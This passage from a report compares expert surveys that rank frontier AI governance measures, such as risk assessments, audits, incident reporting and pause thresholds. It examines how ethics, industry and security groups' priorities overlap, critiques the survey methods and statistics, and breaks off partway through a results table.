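# Expert rankings of frontier AI governance measures and their overlap with measures that ethics, industry and security groups back

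## The measures, the groups and what a ranking measures

A governance measure is any practice, rule or institution meant to reduce harm from AI. Frontier AI governance covers the measures aimed at the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which are built by a small number of companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) extracted 831 separate measures from 13 widely discussed documents by governments, standards bodies and research organisations. Companies cannot adopt all of these at once and legislatures cannot debate them all, so since 2023 researchers have been asking experts which ones matter most.

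The answers can help a funder or campaigner concerned mainly with extreme risk, meaning the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, decide which measures to support. If the measures that specialists in extreme risk rank highest are also the ones that rights organisations, companies and security agencies want, then those groups' work advances them anyway. If the lists differ, someone has to work on the remaining measures separately. Measures with the same name can also do different things. For example, an audit that checks a hiring system for discrimination will not show whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

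### Four constituencies

A constituency is a group with a shared reason for wanting AI governed. Four of them matter most for this comparison.

Extreme-risk specialists are researchers, funders and advocates whose starting point is the possibility that AI will cause mass death or that people will permanently lose control of it. They worry that a model could help someone make a pathogen, or that AI systems could pursue goals nobody intended. Most of the harm they have in mind has not happened, so they rely heavily on forecasts, tests and expert judgement.

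Ethics and rights organisations start from harm to identifiable people, much of it already happening. For example, a screening tool may reject job applicants because of their ethnicity, or a face-recognition system may send the police to the wrong address. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from a legal research institute, lists bias in automated decisions as one of six categories of harm, and privacy and surveillance as another. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* puts discrimination, loss of privacy and fraud among the familiar risks, and the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks among the emerging ones.

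AI companies are concerned first with harms that affect them, such as lawsuits from customers hurt by a product, theft of a model by a competitor, or laws that differ from state to state. They would also have to carry out nearly every measure on any list. Their support for a measure is therefore uniquely informative about its cost, though they have a stake in which measures are adopted.

National-security bodies, such as defence ministries and intelligence services, mainly fear that a hostile state or terrorist group will steal a model or use one to break into a power grid or design a weapon. Many also count falling behind a rival state as a harm. According to MIT Sloan, a panel of 272 AI experts judged national security, information and finance to be the three sectors most vulnerable to AI risks.

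People and organisations can belong to more than one group. A researcher at Google DeepMind who studies loss of control is an extreme-risk specialist and also works for an AI company. RAND, a research organisation that has advised the American military since the 1940s, also surveys experts about catastrophic harm from AI. Apparent agreement between two groups may therefore come partly from counting the same people twice, so it is better to measure overlap by what organisations publicly ask for.

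### The main measures

Some measures aim to find out what a model might do. A pre-deployment risk assessment examines, before release, how the model could cause harm, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. A dangerous-capability evaluation is one input to that assessment. It tests whether the model can do things that would enable mass harm, such as helping to make a weapon. In red teaming, people attack the model as a malicious user would to see whether its safeguards fail. In a third-party audit, an outside body assesses a model or a company with the access it needs, which can include confidential documents.

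Other measures get information out of the company. Incident reporting means telling authorities or other companies about harms, near misses and security breaches, much as airlines report near-collisions. Whistleblower protection allows employees to raise safety concerns without retaliation. Saeri and colleagues give examples that include anonymous reporting channels and limits on agreements that forbid departing staff to criticise their employer. Registration of training runs requires a company to notify a state authority before it trains a model above a certain size.

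Information security protects the model itself, especially its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. The most demanding version could keep out another country's intelligence agency. Customer screening, which banks call "know your customer", means checking who people are before giving them access to a powerful model.

An intolerable-risk threshold is a limit on risk or capability, set in advance, at which development or release must stop. A company can learn from evaluations and audits that a model is dangerous. Setting a threshold commits the company to a response before it has the results, when less money depends on the decision.

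The terms are used much less consistently in practice than these definitions suggest. Saeri and colleagues found that "red teaming" and "risk management" refer to different actors and activities from one document to the next. All 13 of their documents mention risk management, and 125 of the 831 measures fall under that label. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an earlier web version of the same work, gives examples of the label's breadth, including a formal method of hazard analysis and a revised checklist for buying generative AI systems. The researchers warned that an organisation could do nearly anything about AI risk and believe, or claim, that it was doing risk management. "Testing and auditing", the largest category with 127 measures, is similarly broad, covering red teaming, internal and external audits, benchmarks and cash rewards for reporting flaws.

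Many of the 831 measures are also listed without the harm they address. This is a problem because, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative pointed out, someone who wants to reduce misinformation would probably need a different measure from someone worried about a model with dangerous capabilities. Two groups can both endorse "testing" but want tests that have almost nothing in common.

### Four questions a survey can ask

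A survey can ask experts whether companies should adopt a measure, whether it would reduce a specific harm, whether it could become law, and which measures they would choose if they could have only a few. A measure can do well on one of these questions and badly on another.

"Should companies do this?" is the easiest question to answer. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked specialists how much they agreed with 50 statements about what companies should do, on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Mean agreement is the average answer. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a statement, and they can agree with all 50. Loose wording also makes agreement easier, because each respondent can picture the version of the measure they like. Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract phrasing had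 raised agreement.

To rate whether a measure would reduce a named harm, respondents have to judge cause and effect. Customer screening, for example, might keep a terrorist from buying access to a model but would not help a job applicant whom a biased system has rejected. A measure can therefore have a separate effectiveness score for each harm on the questionnaire, and averaging them can hide the score that matters to a particular group. A high score shows only that respondents believe the measure works. Evidence that it does would have to come from places where someone used the measure and observed what happened to the harm.

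Whether a measure could become law depends mostly on politics. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) asked 24 experts based in the United States how desirable and how feasible they found 11 categories of legal and policy measures. Mandatory audits came out among the least promising, although third-party audits had been close to the top of the 2023 survey. Both results can be right because the 2023 statement was that companies should commission audits, while the RAND panel was judging a legal duty to undergo them, including its chances of adoption. An expert could favour the audits, think they work and still expect Congress never to require them. A statute is also not the only route, and *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) considers what business and civil society can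 do to manage the risks.

Of the four questions, only "Which few would you choose?" requires respondents to leave out measures they support. In an invented example, 60 experts consider whether every frontier AI company should publish a glossary of the technical terms in its safety documents. Forty strongly agree, 16 somewhat agree and 4 have no view either way. The mean agreement is (40 × 2 + 16 × 1 + 4 × 0) / 60 = 1.6, and 93% of the panel is in favour. The requirement would also be easy for a legislature to pass. But none of the experts expects a glossary to stop an attack, and none picks it when each may choose only three measures out of fifty.

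Suppose 30 experts on the same panel strongly agree with requiring a government licence for large training runs, and the other 30 strongly disagree. The mean agreement is zero, far below the glossary's, yet the licence could be the first choice of half the panel. A ranking by mean agreement favours measures that few experts oppose. It is useful for finding measures that would be easy to adopt, but misleading as a guide to what experts think would help most.

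These rankings also depend on which measures were listed. Whistleblower protection was not among the 50 statements in the 2023 survey, though a respondent suggested it in the space for missing items. Its absence from the top of that ranking is therefore not evidence of what the specialists thought of it.

### Who answers, and how

Nearly all of these studies use a purposive sample, meaning that the researchers choose respondents for their expertise instead of drawing them at random. They have good reason to, since there is no register of AI governance experts to draw from, and a random sample of the public would contain hardly anyone who knows what a dangerous-capability evaluation is. But the percentages describe only the people who answered. If 90% of a purposive sample supports a measure, the percentage among all experts may differ, because the result depends on whom the researchers invited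 and who chose to reply. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that their list probably leaned towards people they already knew. Adding more respondents of the same kind would narrow the margin of error without correcting that bias.

Some of the studies are Delphi panels, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again, usually for two or three rounds. They answer anonymously so that people respond to an argument and not to the fame of the person making it. By the end of the RAND study, participants had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most of the categories, a change that a single questionnaire could not have detected. However, convergence over the rounds is weaker evidence than it looks, because people may also drift towards the majority or drop out when they disagree with it. Not every Delphi on AI ranks measures.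 *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) summarises the results of a three-round Delphi from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. The ratings show which dangers the experts take most seriously, but not which measures would reduce them.

A variant, the Policy Delphi, maps disagreement instead of seeking consensus. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports one on European AI policy, run in mid-2024 with 29 policymakers, academics, think-tank and NGO staff and a few people from industry. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, but only 12 took part in both, because the organisers let new people join to widen the range of views. They also gave the panel only general findings from the first round. The study is therefore a poor guide to whether experts change their minds, but it is useful for seeing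 how much their answers depend on the form of the question.

### Support and priority

Ojanen and colleagues asked their panel how desirable and how likely various developments were. For strong global institutions for AI governance by the end of the decade, 86% considered them desirable and 28% considered them likely. Most experts also found new ways for citizens to take part in AI governance, such as citizen panels, highly desirable, but far fewer expected them. When the panel ranked priorities, transparency, fairness and trustworthiness came first, followed by safety evaluation of advanced models, and citizen participation came last. The researchers guess that experts favored technical measures because these seemed more feasible. One respondent's comment suggests another reason, that governance mechanisms have to exist before citizens can contribute to them.

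The same panel of about twenty people also answered a question in that round about the most important gaps in the EU's approach, and 45% named the lack of instruments for citizen participation, which tied for second place. So the panel put the same idea last on one list and near the top of another. Respondents also complained that the ranking questions were hard because many of the options seemed equally important, and the researchers dropped rankings from the second round. Some of the differences in a forced ranking are noise, though it still reveals more about priorities than a scale of agreement does.

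A campaigner can expect little resistance to a widely supported measure, at least while it stays general. Priority affects whether anyone will commit staff, money and political favours to a measure, which matters to a funder asking whether other groups are already doing the work. Counting how often a measure appears in published frameworks doesn't show its priority either. Only 9 of the 831 measures that Saeri and colleagues collected concern model alignment, the technical work of making AI systems follow human values and intentions, and they cautioned that frequency need not reflect importance or adoption. An organisation's budget and the demands it refuses to trade away in negotiations are better signs of priority than the length of its list of recommendations.

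## Surveys of specialists in extreme AI risk

Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI ran their survey from 26 April to 8 May 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. They invited 92 people, and 51 (55%) replied. That response rate is high for a survey of AI experts, but 51 people is a small sample for comparing groups or distinguishing between measures with similar scores.

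The team first picked sectors, then organisations, then experts within them, and finally added some people from outside those organisations. They judged expertise by signs such as publications and job role. Respondents took a median of 11 minutes. Someone who answered all 50 statements in that time spent about 13 seconds on each, which is enough for a first reaction but hardly enough to weigh one measure against another. Thirty statements were compulsory, and the 20 optional ones drew between 36 and 39 answers each.

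The statements were about what "AGI labs" should do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meant AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The labs were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta.

About half of the respondents (25 of 51) worked for those same companies. The paper's table gives 44%, but that is a share of all the sectors selected, and respondents could choose more than one. Thirteen people were academics, 13 worked at think tanks or nonprofits, and nobody worked in government. *New Survey*, a summary of the results by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues for a wider audience, lists the 33 respondents who agreed to be named. Eleven of them were at Google DeepMind. The list also includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the philosopher Toby Ord, three people affiliated with the funder Open Philanthropy, and Jason Matheny of RAND.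 The survey covers extreme-risk specialists, many of them company staff, so it provides very little evidence about the views of rights organisations or security agencies.

### What the respondents agreed with

In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, a majority of respondents supported 49 of the 50 measures. The exception was notifying other companies before releasing a powerful model, which 42% supported. Mean agreement across all 50 statements was 1.39, between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree", and only 4.5% of the 2,285 individual ratings expressed disagreement.

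The table shows the five highest-scoring measures, the five lowest, and five from the middle that matter for the comparison with other constituencies.

| Rank | Measure | Mean agreement | Strongly agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pre-deployment risk assessment | 1.90 | 92% | 0% |
| 2 | Dangerous-capability evaluations | 1.88 | 86% | 0% |
| 3 | Third-party model audits | 1.80 | 84% | 2% |
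| 4 | Safety restrictions on how people can use a model | 1.80 | 82% | 0% |
| 5 | Red teaming by outsiders | 1.76 | 82% | 2% |
| 10 | Reporting accidents and near misses | 1.72 | 76% | 2% |
| 16 | Pausing development if a model has sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.61 | 75% | 4% |
| 25 | Military-grade information security | 1.40 | 59% | 6% |
| 30 | Customer screening | 1.35 | 45% | 0% |
| 43 | Registering large training runs with a state authority | 1.06 | 37% | 10% |
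| 46 | Notifying a state authority before release | 0.90 | 25% | 10% |
| 47 | Notifying people whom a model will harm | 0.89 | 22% | 6% |
| 48 | Letting other companies' researchers scrutinise a model | 0.72 | 18% | 15% |
| 49 | Avoiding big jumps in capability between released models | 0.64 | 22% | 16% |
| 50 | Notifying other companies before release | 0.44 | 11% | 13% |

Every measure scored above zero, so a low rank here does not mean that specialists opposed it. For example, registration of training runs ranked 43rd, but 78% of respondents supported it. The researchers guess that people hesitated because the statement left open which state authority would keep the register.

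Some low scores also reflect confusion. A quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" to the statement on enterprise risk management, a standard corporate system for tracking risks across an organisation, and the researchers acknowledge that they should have explained the term. The mean excludes "I don't know" answers, so the score for notifying people whom a model will harm is based on only 28 of the 36 people who responded.

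The survey asked what companies should do, not what would most reduce extreme risk, so respondents could not indicate that one measure would reduce risk far more than another. A plan for responding to cyberattacks and other security incidents came eighth, at 1.74, ahead of pausing the development of dangerous models, at 1.61. The plan probably scored higher because every competent company should have one, it costs little and there is no obvious reason to object to it, not because respondents expected it to prevent more deaths than a pause. In a 2024 survey, by contrast, experts rated effectiveness directly.

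Schuett and colleagues had in mind a process in which companies try out measures, the better ones become accepted practice, standards bodies write them down, and legislators eventually put them into law. They meant their survey to help with the second step, not to rank measures by their effect on risk. Readers misinterpret the list when they treat its order as an order of importance.

### Why the order at the top means little

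So many answers sat at the top of the scale that it could no longer show differences between them, a problem known as a ceiling effect. For pre-deployment risk assessment, 47 of 51 respondents chose "strongly agree", the highest possible answer, and 42 did so for red teaming. A respondent who thought dangerous-capability evaluations were vital and bug bounties merely sensible may well have chosen "strongly agree" for both.

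The highest mean scores are so close that one person's answer can change the ranking. One respondent strongly disagreed with red teaming. If that person had strongly agreed instead, red teaming's mean score would have risen from 1.76 to 1.84, moving it from fifth place to third.

The published standard errors allow a rough check of which measures really differ. They give a 95% confidence interval for each mean, the range of averages consistent with the answers if the respondents were a random sample. They weren't, so the real uncertainty is larger. The interval runs from about 1.80 to 2.00 for pre-deployment risk assessment and from about 1.58 to 1.94 for red teaming. The interval for risk assessment, the first measure, overlaps with those of the next 15, down to pausing development.

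Overlap is a crude test, though, and can hide a real difference. A better test divides the gap between two means by the standard error of that gap. The gap between first and fifth place is 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.10, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap between first place and pausing is 0.29, with a standard error of about 0.13. That would be statistically significant if it were the only comparison, but not after correcting for the many other pairs that could have been compared. Registration of training runs is 0.84 below first place, more than five times the standard error, so that difference is almost certainly not due to chance.

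These calculations treat the ratings of the two measures as if they came from different people. The same people rated both, so comparing each person's two answers would be more precise, and Schuett and colleagues put the response data online. Such a comparison might distinguish a few more pairs of measures, but it would not remove the ceiling effect, because someone who answered "strongly agree" for both measures shows no preference between them.

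The numbers support only a rough sorting. Specialists clearly favoured assessing, testing and outside scrutiny of models over registration, notification and scrutiny by rivals, but they did not clearly favour risk assessments over audits, or audits over incident reporting. The data therefore do not establish that the top five are the five measures experts consider most important.

### Company staff, academics and civil society

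Schuett and colleagues also found that mean agreement with the measures was 1.54 among company staff, 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 among academics. The gaps between company staff and each of the other two groups were statistically significant. They took this to mean that the experts closest to the technology agreed most with the measures. This would be encouraging if correct, since those experts would have to carry the measures out.

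But the result is shaky. The test compared all the individual ratings in one group with all those in another, as if each rating came from a different person. An enthusiastic person tends to rate many measures highly, so treating their ratings as independent makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

The averages are also hard to reconcile with the paper's own tables. Averaging the 50 means printed for each group gives about 1.4 for both company staff and academics and about 1.3 for civil society, so companies and academia are practically the same. The mismatch is possibly because people could tick more than one sector. The text counts 13 academics and 13 people from civil society, while the item tables show 11 of each, so a few respondents may have been grouped differently in different calculations. Whatever the reason, the finding that company staff are keener on governance than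 everyone else deserves little weight.

The researchers found no significant differences between sectors on individual measures, but this doesn't show that the sectors agreed. With groups of 25, 13 and 13 people, the tests could detect only large differences. For registration of training runs, on which opinions varied a fair amount, the difference between the averages of 25 people and 13 people has a standard error of about 0.36. The researchers tested each of 50 measures and corrected for the number of tests, so the largest difference would have to reach roughly 1.2 points to count as significant. That is more than the distance between "somewhat agree" and "neither agree nor disagree". The groups were even smaller for the optional statements. The researchers acknowledge that tests at this size may lack sensitivity.

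Some of the gaps they did find are large enough to be interesting, even if none of them is proof of anything:

| Measure | Company staff | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing development if capabilities are dangerous | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Military-grade information security | 1.28 | 1.45 | 1.73 |
| Registering large training runs | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Notifying a state authority before release | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
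| Notifying people whom a model will harm | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| Scrutiny by other companies' researchers | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Company staff were less supportive of pausing and of involving the state, but more supportive of letting researchers from rival companies look at their models. This is roughly what one would expect from people who trust their own profession more than they trust officials and who would lose out from a pause. The people least affected by a pause were also the most in favour of it, which fits this explanation. But with 50 measures to compare, a few striking gaps would turn up by chance, so any pattern in them is a guess to check against what companies ask for in public.

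The researchers also grouped respondents by their full set of answers to look for camps, but the clusters were poorly separated. Either these 51 people had no distinct camps, or too many of their answers were near the top of the scale for the analysis to detect them.

### What agreement with a general statement is worth

Most of the highest-scoring statements contain a qualifier that makes them easy to agree with. One is that companies should put in place "appropriate" safety restrictions, and another is that they should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. Nobody favours inappropriate restrictions, so the only way to disagree with the first is to oppose restrictions altogether.

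Schuett and colleagues knew this and called the resulting agreement "a feature, not a bug". They argue that a field has to agree on the general idea before it can work out the details. If specialists agree that outside audits should happen, people can then decide who performs them, what access auditors need and what happens when a model fails. A survey that specified all this would have led to disagreement over the wording of its 50 statements, and it would have dated quickly, since in 2023 nobody had much experience of auditing frontier models.

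*Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), a review commissioned by The Unjournal, which publishes assessments of research, is less favourable. The anonymous evaluator called the paper insightful and relevant to policy, but named two main limitations: safety-minded people were probably over-represented among the respondents, and it is hard to infer from agreement with an abstract statement what would happen in practice. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that a second evaluator also rated the paper highly, and disclose that this evaluation involved a minor conflict of interest.

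People who think AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe have little reason to build a career on preventing one, so any sample of specialists in extreme risk will lean towards worry. This first limitation does not matter if the aim is to learn what those specialists think. It becomes a problem when the results are presented as the view of AI experts in general, and the subtitle of *New Survey*, "Broad Expert Consensus for Many AGI Safety and Governance Practices", can easily be read that way.

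The choice of statements may also have pushed scores up. Schuett and colleagues drew part of their list from what companies already did or had announced. They gave pre-deployment risk assessments and dangerous-capability evaluations as examples of existing measures, and third-party model audits as an example of a planned one. These three measures ranked highest. Since half the respondents worked at the companies, many were judging whether their employer should do something it already did or had said it would do. But this can't fully explain the high scores. The researchers found no public information that any company carried out risk assessments before training a model or had an emergency response plan, yet both measures scored 1.65.

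The evaluator's point about abstraction is more serious, and the survey contains some evidence for it. The same panel rated several statements that describe the same aim at different levels of detail. "Adequate measures" against espionage scored 1.63, while security that eventually matches or exceeds that of intelligence agencies, which might be needed to keep a determined state out, scored 1.40. "Appropriate safety restrictions" scored 1.80, but specific ways of restricting access scored lower. Releasing a model in stages scored 1.33. Withholding a powerful model's weights unless the company can show that publishing them is safe scored 1.25, with 14% of respondents against. Offering powerful models only through an interface the company controls scored 1.19, even though the wording was only that companies should "strongly consider" it.

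The detailed versions also require more, so the drop is partly a reaction to the stricter requirements. Legislators would face the same reaction, because they can't pass a law that only requires "adequate" measures without specifying them.

Support for disclosure also varied with the kind of information. Respondents strongly supported reporting accidents and near misses to state authorities and other companies, at 1.72. For information about a forthcoming release, support fell to 0.90 for telling state authorities and 0.44 for telling other companies. The researchers didn't ask for reasons. One possible reason is that an accident report has an obvious use, while advance notice of a launch might leak commercial plans or set off a race to release first. The researchers wondered whether respondents thought that rivals would never warn each other, and pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's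 Claude had come out on the same day, which seemed unlikely to be a coincidence.

The strongest evidence that the details are where the difficulty lies comes from the researchers themselves. On 5 May 2023, while the survey was open, they held a one-hour online workshop for the people they had invited, and 21 attended. They asked what was standing in the way of good practice. Among the answers were:

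- There were no agreed criteria for model audits or dangerous-capability evaluations.
- A company might give up profit for safety only if its competitors did the same.
- Antitrust law might stop companies from cooperating on safety.
- If a company wrote down a risk it had found, someone could later use the document against it in court.

Audits and evaluations were in the top three. Nearly all the specialists agreed that companies should do them, but they also said there was not yet a settled way to tell whether a company had done them well.

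The general agreement is still informative. The survey could have found in 2023, for example, that half of the specialists rejected outside audits, which would have been important to know, but it did not. Still, a funder can't conclude from the agreement that the difficult work is done.

The researchers urged companies to appoint a chief risk officer, set up a board risk committee and create an internal audit team. These measures scored between 1.29 and 1.39, in the lower half of the ranking or close to the middle. The researchers chose them because no company seemed to have them, whereas all three leading companies already did red teaming. This is a sensible way to decide where extra effort would help most, but it relies on what companies lacked at the time rather than on how the measures ranked.

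### What was missing from the list

At the end of the survey, respondents could name measures that the researchers had left out. They suggested 50 more, as many as the original list contained. Only two, an internal review board and a "merge and assist" clause, were suggested by more than one person. Under a "merge and assist" clause, a company promises to stop competing with a rival that is close to building AGI safely and to help it instead.

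The suggestions cover many concerns of rights organisations that the original 50 statements barely touched. According to Schuett and colleagues, respondents proposed that companies disclose the sources of their training data, the labour used to prepare it and the environmental impact. They also proposed ways for affected communities to give feedback, citizens' assemblies on how much risk is acceptable, and reporting to an international organisation committed to human rights. Other suggestions, such as caps on model size, would restrict AI development more than the original statements would.

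Like whistleblower protection, these measures are missing from the ranking because the researchers did not ask about them. The suggestions show that at least some people in this community thought of them without prompting, but not that specialists would have ranked them highly, since almost none came from more than one person.

### What happens when the questions get more detailed

In a later study, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts harder questions about one type of measure, the limits at which a company must do something about a model. They worked with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, and collected answers from mid-September to mid-October 2024. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part and 116 finished. Most of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts from government, business,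 academia and civil society. The other 111 were AI researchers outside the network.

The respondents rated 98 statements on the same scale from -2 to 2 and had to consider several kinds of limit. A compute threshold depends on the computing power used to train a model. A capability threshold depends on what the model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate for that. A risk threshold depends on the likelihood and severity of harm. The researchers used "red line" for a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Red lines and risk thresholds set at the level of unacceptable risk come closest to what this report calls intolerable-risk thresholds.

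Respondents again agreed with general statements, such as that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold (1.56) and that thresholds should be enforceable (1.46). Unlike in 2023, they also rejected some statements. They strongly disagreed that companies alone should set thresholds (-1.43) and mildly disagreed that governments alone should (-0.42), preferring panels of different stakeholders (1.08). The difference from 2023 is partly due to survey design, because nobody can consistently agree both that companies alone should decide and that governments alone should, and the 2023 list had no such incompatible pairs.

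Pausing is the best example of how much the wording matters, since both surveys covered it.

| Statement | Survey | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 2023 | 1.61 |
| If a model crosses a red line, the company should pause development and deployment | 2025 | 1.27 |
| Red lines should determine whether development pauses | 2025 | 0.93 |
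| If a model exceeds a capability threshold and the company can't provide adequate safeguards, it should pause | 2025 | 0.83 |
| Capability thresholds should determine whether development pauses | 2025 | 0.50 |

Among the 2025 statements on pausing, the highest score went to the statement that a company should stop when a model crosses a red line. Agreement is nearly automatic, because a red line is by definition unacceptable to cross. When the trigger was a capability threshold, respondents had to consider whether the threshold was in the right place and whether better safeguards would do instead, and support fell by more than half. The capability threshold statement also divided the panel more than almost any other. A strict rule against releasing a model above a risk threshold scored 0.00 on average, which Schuett and colleagues attribute to the unreliability of current methods for estimating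 risk.

The two surveys had different respondents, so they don't prove that detail alone lowered the scores. The OECD's network is broader than the 2023 panel and may contain more people who doubt that a pause will ever be necessary. The differences within the 2025 survey are better evidence, but the number of people answering fell from one question to the next because every question was optional.

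Audits show the same pattern. The 2023 statement about third-party model audits, which didn't specify who the auditors would be, scored 1.80. In 2025, having accredited third parties check whether a model exceeds a threshold scored 1.28, and a version that also allowed unaccredited auditors scored 0.46. People who support audits evidently care a lot about who does them, which a general question about audits doesn't reveal.

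However, detail doesn't always reduce support. In 2023, notifying "appropriate state actors" before releasing any powerful model scored 0.90. In 2025, notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold scored 1.16, and notifying the government scored 1.04. The more detailed statement named possible recipients, such as the EU's AI Office, and gave a reason for the notification, which may have removed a worry. Detail seems to reduce support when it reveals a choice that people disagree about, and can increase support when it addresses an objection.

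Respondents to the 2025 survey agreed that the limitations of current model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and check (1.21). They also agreed that it is unclear which safeguards are adequate for which capabilities (1.13), and that companies may play down risks to stay under a limit (1.44). These doubts are compatible with near-unanimous support for dangerous-capability evaluations, the second-highest measure in the 2023 ranking, because a test can be worth requiring even if it misses many cases. But the mean agreement of 1.88 for evaluations shouldn't be read as confidence that they work.

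The thresholds survey also gives some support to the idea that companies are less keen on involving the state. Private-sector respondents averaged 0.50 on notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, while everyone else averaged 1.33. On using compute thresholds to select models for closer scrutiny, the private sector was slightly opposed, at -0.17, and the others were in favour, at 0.79. "Private sector" here includes far more than the few companies that build frontier models, and the researchers reported the largest gaps out of 98 statements, so these figures probably exaggerate the difference somewhat. The groups may also have been small, since the printed averages are consistent with about 12 private-sector respondents and 33 others. Still, two surveys with mostly different respondents found a difference in the same direction.

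### What people propose without a list

Alongside the expert survey, Schuett and colleagues ran a public consultation from late July to the start of October 2024. It used six open questions instead of statements to rate, and 45 people answered. The consultation is a useful check on the survey because people tend to approve of whatever is on a list they are given, and open questions show what they bring up themselves.

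Asked what should happen when a model exceeds a threshold, 15 people suggested continuous monitoring and testing, 13 suggested accountability and liability requirements, and 10 wanted detailed plans for reducing the risk. Only five called for mandatory third-party evaluation through licensing or certification, which is surprisingly few given that 98% of the 2023 respondents endorsed audits, a closely related measure. The comparison is loose, because the 45 consultation respondents volunteered to comment on a website and are not a sample of experts, and because licensing is a heavier demand than a voluntary audit. Still, it suggests that support for audits can be very wide even when audits aren't the first measure people think of. Liability came up often in the consultation but was not among the 50 statements in the 2023 survey, which covered what companies should do rather than what courts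 should do.

Open questions also let participants reject a survey's premise. Some doubted that thresholds were a suitable tool at all, because the risks are so hard to estimate. The expert survey had not asked about this, and Schuett and colleagues concede that by asking for views on 98 details of thresholds, they may have implied that thresholds were desirable. The same criticism applies to the 2023 survey and most others of this kind, because listing measures implies that someone thinks they are good ideas.

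### Should anyone poll experts about this?

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, sent 229 people in the same community a questionnaire about intermediate goals for AI governance. An intermediate goal is worth achieving because it makes a catastrophe less likely, even if it has little value in itself. Examples might include a treaty on training runs or better security at the leading companies. Rethink Priorities limited how people could share the results, so they can't serve as a public ranking to compare with the others. A list of goals to pursue would still help a funder more directly than a list of things companies ought to do.

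One objection to all such surveys is that goals should follow from an argument about how a catastrophe could happen and what would prevent it, not from a count of votes. If thieves are likely to steal a model, security matters just as much whether or not most specialists remember to mention it. A poll can also make a weak idea look authoritative. People then adopt the idea because experts support it, and the next poll records their support even though nobody has checked the reasoning.

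The objection is especially strong in a field this small. Averaging many opinions works well when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out. Specialists in extreme risk read the same papers, move between the same organisations and take money from the same funders. If they share a mistaken assumption, surveying more of them will only make it look better supported. The 2023 survey also collected no reasons alongside its scores, so readers can't check the argument behind a popular measure.

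Arguments about AI governance are long and have many uncertain steps, so two careful people can start from the same facts and reach opposite conclusions. A funder who reads one persuasive essay gets only one person's view. Specialists also know things that never appear in published arguments, such as whether a company's security team could meet a given standard or whether a particular evaluation gives usable results. A survey can capture some of that knowledge, and it can show a writer that half the field disagrees with an idea they thought was obvious.

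The two approaches are most useful together, and a survey could combine them by asking respondents what harm they expect a measure to prevent and how. Schuett and colleagues recommended that later studies examine the reasons behind experts' answers. Readers could then tell whether 50 people supported audits for the same good reason, for different reasons, or because supporting audits seemed responsible.

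## Effectiveness ratings by experts from five fields

In 2023, Schuett and colleagues asked specialists what companies should do. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked which harms each measure would reduce and collected written reasons along with the ratings. They invited experts from five fields: AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination and bias. All of them rated the same 27 measures, so the results are a fairly direct test of whether one measure can serve people with different worries.

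The researchers approached 303 people, and 76 replied. Of these, 29 specialised in AI safety, 14 in discrimination and bias, 13 in democratic processes, 12 in weapons of mass destruction and 8 in critical infrastructure. Each respondent rated every measure against four kinds of harm, which the researchers took from the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI:

- disruption of critical sectors, for example through cyberattacks
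- damage to democratic processes, such as elections and public debate
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and other serious risks to public health and safety
- harmful bias and discrimination

Respondents rated how strongly they agreed that a measure would effectively reduce each harm. They could also answer "I don't know" or say that the measure was not yet technically feasible. Then they picked the ten measures they thought would together do most to reduce systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Respondents did not rate loss of human control separately, so the ratings for weapons are the survey's closest measure of extreme risk.

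The researchers asked respondents to rate how effective each measure would be if the law required it, companies carried it out well and a capable regulator supervised them.

Some of the measures also differed from the 2023 measures of the same name. Pre-deployment risk assessment now included dangerous-capability evaluations, which had been a separate item. Incident reporting now included sharing intelligence about cyberattacks. A measure called "risk-focused governance structures" combined a board risk committee, a chief risk officer, an ethics board, an internal audit team and a rule that several people must approve important decisions.

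### Which harms the measures would reduce

Uuk and colleagues chose eight priority measures, based on the ratings and on how often respondents included each measure in their ten choices. The four harm columns show the percentage of all 76 respondents who somewhat or strongly agreed that the measure would work against that harm.

| Measure | Weapons | Critical sectors | Bias | Democracy | Picked in the ten |
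|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits before deployment | 87% | 79% | 79% | 62% | 64% |
| Incident reporting and security information sharing | 91% | 91% | 70% | 72% | 55% |
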